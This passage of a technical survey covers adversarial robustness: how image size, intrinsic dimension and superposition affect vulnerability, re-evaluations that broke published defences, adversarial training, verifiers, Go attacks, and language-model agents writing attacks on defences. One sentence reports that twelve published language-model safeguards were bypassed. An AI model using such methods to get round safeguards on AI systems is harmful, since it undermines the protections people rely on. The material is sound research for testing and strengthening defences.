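### The same photographs at four sizes

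Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, using the three image collections whose classes they had found to be localised. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 in 30. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures, and the task is to name which of ten AI generators made each one. The researchers shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the subject matter was the same at every size.

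For each collection and size they trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI that they left unchanged. Each came in four versions, with no defence, JPEG compression of the input, denoising or adversarial training, for a total of 192 networks. A gradient attack then took small steps from each correctly classified image until the label changed. The main result for each network is the mean squared change per coordinate (MSE) needed to fool it on 90% of these images.

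The table compares the most robust of the 16 networks at 64 and 400 pixels. The MSE and the l2 length are based on brightness values from 0 to 1, and the l2 length equals √(n · MSE).

| Collection | MSE at 64 | MSE at 400 | Fall in MSE | Typical change in levels (of 255) | l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15-fold | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 5.6-fold | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
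| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 23-fold | 2.2 → 0.45 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The change per coordinate fell in all three collections, but the l2 length of the perturbation rose. A colour image of 400 by 400 pixels has 480,000 coordinates, 39 times as many as one of 64 by 64, so the l2 length falls only if the MSE falls more than 39-fold. The larger images would therefore be easier to attack under a fixed limit per pixel, but harder under a fixed l2 limit.

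Two simple predictions help to interpret these falls. If a classifier first shrank every image to 64 pixels, a successful attack would need the same MSE at every size. If the √n growth at initialisation carried over fully to trained networks, the MSE would fall 39-fold and the l2 length would not change. The most robust networks lie between these predictions, as do all 16 Food-30 networks. In ResynthDB, however, the MSE of seven of the 16 networks fell more than 39-fold, so even the l2 length of a successful attack shrank. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the MSE fell 235-fold. Telling generators apart probably depends on faint, fine-grained traces, which would explain why the effect is strongest in ResynthDB.

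The 15-fold fall for VegSeed is due in large part to one unusually robust EfficientNet at 64 pixels. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at the other three sizes, and its MSE fell 5.6-fold between 64 and 400 pixels, the same factor as for Food-30.

These results also show that the larger networks were far less robust than they could have been. Someone could shrink the 400-pixel seed photographs by averaging and pass them to the best 64-pixel network. By the averaging argument for enlarged digits, an attacker would then need an MSE of roughly 0.00067 or more, about 15 times what the best 400-pixel network withstood. This would lose some accuracy on unaltered images, which was typically lower at small sizes. When perturbations are very small, that loss can matter more than the added robustness, so a network for larger images may still give more correct answers overall.

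The CLIP networks complicate the explanation based on input size. CLIP accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so these 48 networks resize every image to that first, and the encoder always receives 150,528 numbers. The MSE needed to fool them still fell as the original images got larger, for example 10-fold on VegSeed and 6.5-fold on Food-30 without a defence. The initial scale of the weights can't explain this, because the encoder was identical at every size.

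One possible reason is that enlarging a 64-pixel image spreads each of the attacker's changes over several neighbouring pixels, which rules out fine-grained patterns. This assumes that the attack changes the image before CLIP resizes it. If the attack changes the resized copy, the images differed only in content, and the l2 length needed would have fallen. The l2 length in the last row of the table would then be 0.7 instead of 1.2, because the most robust ResynthDB network at 400 pixels was a CLIP network.

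Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. At 64 pixels, these needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the MSE of an ordinary attack, averaged over the possible target labels. At 400 pixels, the ratio was 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30, but 3.9 for ResynthDB. By their theorem, the ratio approaches 1 as n grows if every label takes up at least a fixed share of the cube and the density of each class stays bounded. Their localisation measurements contradict the second condition, so the theorem does not explain the trend.

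### Extra coordinates that carry little information

Intrinsic dimension stays low even when an image has many pixels. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated it with three standard methods. Their estimates were 13 to 38 for handwritten digits, which have 784 coordinates, and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. They also proved, for a simplified kind of data, that a wider gap between the intrinsic dimension and the number of coordinates makes a trained network more vulnerable.

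In this model, the data form clusters. Each cluster varies in only d directions of a D-dimensional input space and has its own random offset, which mostly points in the other D − d directions. The cluster centres are nearly at right angles to one another. A ReLU network with one hidden layer trains on these data, without adversarial examples, until its loss approaches zero. With high probability, it then classifies new examples from the clusters correctly, however large D − d is. But as D − d grows, an ever smaller perturbation off the data surface is enough to change its classification, and the size needed tends to zero in the l-infinity norm.

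Every training example in a cluster has the same offset, so training puts some weight on the offset's direction. On ordinary data this weight adds a constant to each neuron, which a test would not reveal. An attacker can change that contribution freely, because the training data never vary in the offset directions and the network therefore never learned to ignore them.

This result depends on the offsets. Without them, all the data would lie in one d-dimensional subspace. A fully trained network would then have no weight outside that subspace, and perturbations off it would not affect the network's output. Haldar and colleagues note that real training stops earlier, so some of the random initial weights remain outside the subspace and leave a similar weakness.

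Extra inputs can have the same effect outside images. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied networks that detect intrusions from 123 features of network traffic. They ranked the features by how well each separates the types of traffic, and the top 12 accounted for about 95% of the total importance. They trained networks on the top 12, 30, 50, 75, 100 or all 123 features, with one to five hidden layers, and tested about 2,200 configurations against three gradient attacks.

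The attacks generally succeeded more often when the network had more features. But going from 12 to 30 features lowered the success rate at some attack strengths, perhaps because the 12 features were so influential that any change to them mattered a lot. Going beyond 30 features barely improved detection. At the strongest attack setting, a network with one hidden layer and 30 features failed on fewer than 30% of inputs, while deeper, adversarially trained networks that used all 123 features failed on more than 50%.

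These figures probably overstate the small network's robustness. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLU networks over other types to gradient masking, in which the gradient vanishes and gives the attack no direction to follow. Adversarial examples may still exist, and a search without gradients could find them. The attacker could also change every feature by a fixed amount, so the total length of the perturbation grew with the number of features, as it did for images. Real traffic does not allow every feature to be changed freely, and elShehaby and Matrawy call it highly unrealistic that an intruder would have the detector's gradients.

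### How widely a network spreads its classes

Networks with the same input dimension can differ greatly in robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared 18 networks for CIFAR-10, all with an input dimension of 3,072. For each network and class, they studied the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from images of random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%.

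They measured the dimension of each set mainly with the participation ratio,

*(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),*

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is n if the samples vary equally in all n directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. For a standard network with 95% accuracy and no robust accuracy, it was about 3,060. For real photographs of one class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20. Nearly all of the standard network's confident "cats" look like noise to a person.

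CLIP gave similar results, even when the "class" was a string of meaningless letters. On ImageNet, the classes of a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

#### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in almost every direction must pass close to every image. They illustrate this with a class shaped like a flat d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

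*(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,*

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The mean squared difference between two random points in the cube is 1/6 per coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so those directions contribute the full (D − d)/6 to the mean squared distance. In the other d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's radius adds to the distance.

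For D = 3,072 and a 20-dimensional class, the squared distance is about 510. For a 3,072-dimensional class whose radii vary between 6 and 30, it is about 50. The formula gives only 11 here because it treats the uneven ellipsoid as a ball. A squared distance of 50 is an l2 distance of about 7, which is still four times the length of the largest perturbation under the usual limit of 8 levels per coordinate. The model explains why the distance falls as d grows, but not why real adversarial examples are so close.

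#### What the comparison of networks can show

Across the 18 networks, lower participation ratios went with higher robust accuracy. The most robust networks had ratios of about 250. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and samples from them were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a network can be considerably robust without a low ratio.

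This correlation does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness. None of the networks was trained to reduce the dimension, and adversarial training might lower the dimension and increase robustness separately. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. Testing the causal claim would require lowering the dimension directly and checking whether robustness increases.

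Sampling from noise also affects the measurement. Pure noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to a noise image, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their participation ratio is close to 3,072. A high ratio therefore partly reflects how easy the set is to reach from noise. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which is different from the set's dimension. Strictly, each of these sets is 3,072-dimensional for any continuous network, because an input with more than 90% confidence stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction.

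To check whether distances measured from noise are informative about photographs, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for images the network confidently classifies as trucks, this time starting from real images of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise. This supports using noise to compare distances to the sets, but it does not test the dimension estimates.

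### Fewer dimensions inside the network

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that a lower dimension inside the network goes with less robustness, even if a lower input dimension goes with more. Networks often represent more features than a hidden layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature changes the apparent strength of others.

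An attacker can use this. For example, suppose an input lists the evidence for four classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A network with only two internal dimensions could store classes 1 to 4 as the directions right, up, left and down. Its score for class 1 would then be the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and its score for class 2 would be the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4.

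| Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | class 1 | class 1 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | class 2 | class 1 |

Adding a little evidence for class 3 makes the network choose class 2. With four internal dimensions, each class could have its own direction, and the attacker would have to change which class really has the most evidence.

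Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on tasks of this kind. When the networks had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers added classes but kept the number of internal dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily. A gradient attack also found perturbations that pointed almost exactly where predicted from the overlap between the classes' directions.

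Their evidence from image classifiers is less direct. They narrowed the last hidden layer of CIFAR-10 networks to between 2 and 10 dimensions and measured how well the overlap predicted an attack's effects on the scores of uninvolved classes. The correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. This shows that attacks on the narrower networks exploit the overlap, but not that these attacks need smaller perturbations. The two-dimensional network was much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

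This does not contradict Salvatore and colleagues, because the participation ratio describes how far a class spreads through the input space, while superposition depends on how many directions a hidden layer has for its features. A network could in principle have narrow classes and a wide hidden layer.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, attribute adversarial fragility to a different kind of compression, in which a network bases its decision on only a small part of what distinguishes the classes. Their simplest example has d classes in d dimensions, with one training example per class whose coordinates are random Gaussian numbers. The network outputs 1 for the right class and 0 for the others on every training example.

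For a class's score to be 0 on all the other examples, it can't depend on any direction that those d − 1 examples span. In the linear case used in the proof, this leaves only one direction. An example's length is about √d, but its component along that direction is typically only about 1. So a perturbation of length about 2 is typically enough to switch the network's output from one class to another, for any d.

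A classifier that picks the nearest training example uses all d directions and withstands perturbations of about √(d/2), or 39 when d is 3,072. The result depends on having about as many examples as dimensions. With half as many, the component of each example that the others do not share would have a length of about 39 instead of 1. Gao and colleagues prove related results for deeper networks and many more examples, but still for artificial data. In their basic example, a higher input dimension moves the classes further apart, which makes the nearest-example classifier more robust but not the network.

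## What happened when defences were attacked

Exact verification is too slow for most networks of useful size, so researchers usually attack a network and count the test inputs on which every attack fails. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since the attacks may have missed some adversarial examples.

A network's measured accuracy under attack can fall in later tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network published by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues. Under attacks that changed images by up to about 8 brightness levels, it still classified 47% of the test images correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, now lists it at 44.04%. A proof can limit how far such a score may fall. Another network on the leaderboard classifies 32.64% of images correctly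 under attack, and a proof guarantees 32.24%, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point.

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also accepts attacks from outsiders and records the lowest score anyone has achieved against each model. These outside attacks matter most when a defence includes an unusual component. Adding an operation called MeanSparse to the leaderboard's top network raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that took the operation into account lowered the score to 73.10%.

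### Three rounds of re-evaluation

Three studies tested published defences with attacks designed for each one. Carlini and Wagner (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017) attacked ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences of various kinds, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) attacked thirteen more. All three studies allowed the attacker to know the whole model and its defence.

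| Year | Tested | Selection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 detectors | The first seven papers on detection | None withstood an attacker who knew the detector |
| 2018 | 9 defences | Accepted at one conference (ICLR), with claims against a fully informed attacker but no proofs | 6 failed completely, 1 partly, 2 lived up to their claims |
| 2020 | 13 defences | Chosen from three conferences for variety | All 13 fell well short of their claims |

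Thirty of the 32 defences failed at least partly. The two that held were both forms of adversarial training.

#### 2017: attackers who know about the detector

Three of the ten detectors used networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, two of these caught about 98% of the adversarial examples made by an attacker who didn't know about the detector. An attacker who does know can treat the classifier and the detector as one function with an eleventh label, "adversarial", and search for an image that gets a chosen digit label instead. This worked every time against both detectors, with perturbations only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

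The most effective detector switched off random neurons and checked whether the network's answers stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed perturbations about five times as large to evade it, but these were still invisible to people. Another detector checked whether an image resembled the training images in the network's last hidden layer. It nearly doubled the perturbation needed for digits but was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the originals.

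Most of the detectors that helped on handwritten digits helped much less on photographs. This is weak evidence about input dimension, because photographs have more coordinates than digits (3,072 instead of 784) but also differ in many other ways. Carlini and Wagner's main complaint was that many of the original papers had tested their detectors with weak attacks or only on handwritten digits, and had not tried an attacker who knew about the detector.

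#### 2018: gradients that lead nowhere

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they studied left the adversarial examples in place but made the gradient useless for finding them, an effect they call obfuscated gradients.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the steps with smooth ramps when they computed the gradient. An attack using this approximate gradient reduced the network's accuracy from a reported 50% to zero. When the defence's designers combined it with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. That is less than adversarial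 training achieves alone, probably because the designers had trained against a weaker attack.

Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had tested an attack on a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random patterns at each step of their attack.

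Some attack results are warning signs that a test is unreliable. For example, random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it can replace the entire image, so if it fails, the problem is with the attack.

#### 2020: adaptive attacks that were too weak

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences and still lowered the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. Often the original attack had optimised the wrong objective or contained a mistake.

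One system had a separate detector for each label and accepted an answer only if that label's detector agreed. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to be robust because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong labels' detectors at once, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Targeting one label at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another.

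Another detector appeared robust partly because of how its designers had programmed their test attack. The standard l-infinity attack changes every coordinate by a fixed amount, using only the sign of the gradient. The designers' code also used the gradient's size, which can be 10⁻⁵ or less when a network is confident, so the attack barely changed some images. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one version of the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and another 32%, when the two should have differed by only a few percentage points. Their own attack reduced the system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without triggering the detector.

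Tramèr and colleagues warn against simply reusing their attacks on later defences. For any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, so passing a fixed list of attacks, however long, never establishes robustness. AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences. On two of these, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely.

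### Failed attacks rarely reach print

The failure rate in these studies, 30 in 32, is not a reliable estimate for all defences. RobustBench counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and researchers have little reason to publish an attack that didn't work. Even a successful attack on a single defence rarely counts as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to break many at once. If a defence withstood a serious outside attack, there may be no record of it.

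The three studies limited this bias by reporting on every defence on a list. Athalye and colleagues covered all the defences at one conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues state that they reported every defence they had initially selected, though they chose these for variety, not at random. Even in a random sample, thirteen failures out of thirteen would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with one in five defences overall surviving. A study in which most of the attacks failed might also never have been published.

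RobustBench is useful here because it lists models that hold up as well as those that don't. An additional attack has lowered the score by more than one point for only four of its 98 defended models, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many people tried to break the other 94.

The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that a defence's own evaluation, even one with an adaptive attack, has poorly predicted how the defence would do against outside attackers. The successful attacks also prove that the models they targeted can fail, whether or not the untested defences would hold.

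### Why adversarial training has lasted

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that make the network do well on the worst perturbation of each training example:

*minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)].*

Here x is a training input, y is its label, δ is the perturbation, and L is the loss, which is high when the network f is wrong. The attacker controls the inner maximum, and the defender controls the outer minimum.

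Finding the true maximum is too hard, so training uses a short search. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 starts at a random point in the ball and takes ten steps. Each step moves every coordinate by 2 brightness levels in the direction that raises the loss, then returns any coordinate more than 8 levels from its original value to that limit. The network trains on the resulting image. Each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

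The search finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest. Brau and colleagues point out that training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A network can reduce this bound by becoming either more robust or harder to search.

The second outcome is a risk when the search is very short. "Fast" adversarial training uses a single-step search, and some networks suddenly learn to resist that step while losing their robustness to longer searches, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast configuration collapsed in about half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With a safeguard the paper introduces, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks kept 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Only one method in the comparison did better, and it used several steps and took several times as much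 computation.

Unlike the defences that failed, adversarial training with a longer search leaves the gradient usable. An attack on the finished network can then make steady progress, so if it fails on an image, that is better evidence that the image is robust. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in Mądry and colleagues' network, whose designers had already run the checks that would reveal them.

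The other defence that held up in the 2018 study was a variant called cascade adversarial training. Its designers claimed only 16% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70% at the same perturbation size. A re-evaluation tests whether a claim is accurate, so a weak defence can pass if its designers describe it honestly.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may still be vulnerable to perturbations bounded in a different norm.

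### How much data robustness takes

A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method can classify its training images almost perfectly, even under attack, and still do badly on new images under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). It classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 47% under attack, roughly 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images.

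Schmidt and colleagues proved that some tasks need more data for robust classification than for ordinary classification, and that the gap grows with input dimension. In their main example, the two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions with opposite centres. Each coordinate of a centre has a typical size of 1, and the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate grows like d^¼, which keeps ordinary classification about equally easy as d increases.

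A single training example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. The classifier computes a weighted total of a new input's coordinates, using the training example's coordinates as weights. In that total, the contributions from the two centres add up to about d, while the noise mostly cancels.

As with any linear classifier, an attacker can move the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, most weights consist largely of noise of size σ, so the total moves by roughly εσd. This exceeds d once σ is larger than 1/ε. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, and the classifier withstands the attack if

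*n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.*

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can reduce the number of examples needed by much more than a factor of log d. Going from 3,072 to 150,528 coordinates therefore increases that number about sevenfold for the same ε, while ordinary classification still takes one example.

A second task has the same dimension and is just as easy without an attacker, but every coordinate is either −1 or 1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for a robust classifier. Linear classifiers can't round, and they still need many more examples. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to an ordinary digit network made it almost as robust as the best networks of the time against changes of a tenth of the brightness range.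 The need for extra data therefore depends on the type of data and the type of classifier as well as the number of coordinates.

The theorem applies to Gaussian data, and photographs are not Gaussian, so it does not prove that CIFAR-10 networks fail for lack of data. Later progress is consistent with that explanation, however, since nearly all of the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench used millions of artificially generated training images.

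### The CIFAR-10 record and its apparent ceiling

As of April 2026, the best confirmed score on RobustBench for changes of up to 8 levels was 73.71%, from a network that classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it on 300 million generated images as well as real ones, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and described it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

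Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far more computation could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 and 100 million images and fitted the formula

*loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,*

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as networks and datasets grow, but E remains. With perfectly realistic generated images, the fit predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips then in use.

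This estimate extrapolates to roughly a billion times the computation used for the record, so the exact figure is unreliable. It also assumes the same family of networks and training method. Better algorithms could reduce the computation needed, and the study's own choice of network and dataset sizes already beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. The estimate mainly shows that scaling up this method alone is not feasible.

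The ceiling may exist because some attacked images also fool people. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the record network. If they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues, with help from GPT-4's answers, judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed their original subject. In 39% of these (about 280 images, or just under 3% of the test set), most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. The corrupted-instance definition counts these images as failures because it keeps the original label.

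Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The adjusted network score may be too generous, because where the attack produced an unclear image, a different perturbation within the same limit might have fooled the network and left the subject recognisable. The human figures also come from three people, and the perturbations were designed to fool the network rather than them. Even after this adjustment, the best network is about 17 points below the human estimate, on images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

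### Attacks written by language models

Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. This objection may not apply to a language model that reads each defence's code and writes a new attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break 75 defences. Of these, 51 used code from real research projects, and 24 were simplified versions written as course exercises. The language model received the defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its perturbations cut the defence's accuracy to less than half. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. (The paper's text counts 6 of 51, which is closer to 12%, and a figure caption gives 9 of 51.) With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 54% for the exercises and 21% for the real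 defences.

Both agents followed four steps, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show where it got stuck:

| Step | Real defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The models tested failed most often before they could begin an attack. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version did not have. People struggle with such code too. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could run the defences from only 46 of them.

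These results date from March 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced both versions of Claude, so they are a baseline for automated attacks rather than a guide to what current agents can do. The task suits automation because anyone can check an attack by running the defended network on the altered images. Each attempt cost between 51 cents and $3.74. If such agents become reliable, researchers could test every new defence cheaply, and a standard record of failed attempts could reduce the bias towards reporting broken defences.

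### Failures without a distance measure

Attackers have exposed similar weaknesses in programs that play the board game Go, although these programs have no perturbation ball. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to attack KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games when KataGo played at superhuman settings.

The attacker does not play Go well by ordinary standards. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The same strategy worked against other top programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Years of self-play had made KataGo extremely strong on average but had not removed this failure, much as millions of random tests can miss an accurate classifier's errors.

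Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions that contain the weakness | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks they were built for, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring strategy, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of that strategy but not the strategy in general.

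Safeguards for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) bypassed all twelve published defences they tested, with success rates above 90% for most.

Attackers have the same advantage over defenders in Go. One loss refutes a claim that a program never loses, and anyone can check it by replaying the moves, while the defender has to prepare for every possible line of play. The attacker can also adapt after seeing the defence. In one respect Go is a cleaner test than image classification, because the rules determine who won, whereas people can disagree about whether an altered picture still shows a horse.

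The Go results don't show how input dimension affects robustness, because the researchers did not vary the board size. They also offer no equivalent of the smaller radius available for images. If an image classifier fails at 8 brightness levels, its developer can reduce the claim to 4 and may be able to prove it. The developer of a Go program would first have to define a limited set of games for the guarantee to cover, and an opponent would have no reason to stay within that set.

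## What certificates prove and how dimension limits them

A certificate proves that no perturbation below a stated size produces an adversarial example, which a failed attack cannot prove. The proof can come from calculating bounds on the network's outputs, building the network so that small input changes have small effects, or averaging its answers over random noise. Input dimension limits these methods much more severely in the l-infinity norm than in l2.

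### Bounding all the inputs at once

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

*h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  score = h₁ − h₂.*

It answers "yes" if the score is above zero. At the input (1, 0.5) the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the calculation with a range:

1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
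2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
3. The score is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6.

Every input in the square gets a "yes". There are infinitely many of them, but the proof took only a few additions.

If the attacker can change each input by 0.3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.2, which proves nothing. It combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, although no input produces both, since h₁ is smallest when x₁ is small and h₂ is largest when x₁ is large. A better method keeps track of how both depend on the inputs. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, and on that range ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.917(z + 0.1). Replacing h₂ with this line gives

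*score ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092,*

which is at least 0.35 everywhere in the square, so the network is robust there.

At 0.45 the line is also too crude, so the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. The answer is "yes" in both cases.

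| Permitted change | Lower bound from intervals | From straight lines | From splitting (exact) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | robust |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | robust |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.10 | 0.1 | robust |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.55 | −0.2 | fails at (1, −0.1) |

Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the network is not robust, and incomplete if it may answer "unknown" instead. A verifier that uses only interval or straight-line bounds is incomplete. Splitting makes it complete, but each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, as expected from the hardness results. The best current tools compute straight-line bounds on a graphics processor, adjust the slopes to tighten the bounds, and split only where they are still too weak.

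Input dimension affects the number of cases indirectly, through the number of undecided ReLUs. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount, the changes add up, so a neuron's input can usually vary more when it reads more coordinates. More ReLUs can then switch on or off inside the ball, which makes the bounds looser and the search longer.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, or 94% of the problems in total. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

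The table gives the winner's results on six of the 24 benchmarks in the main track.

| Networks | Parameters | Input dimension | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
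| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

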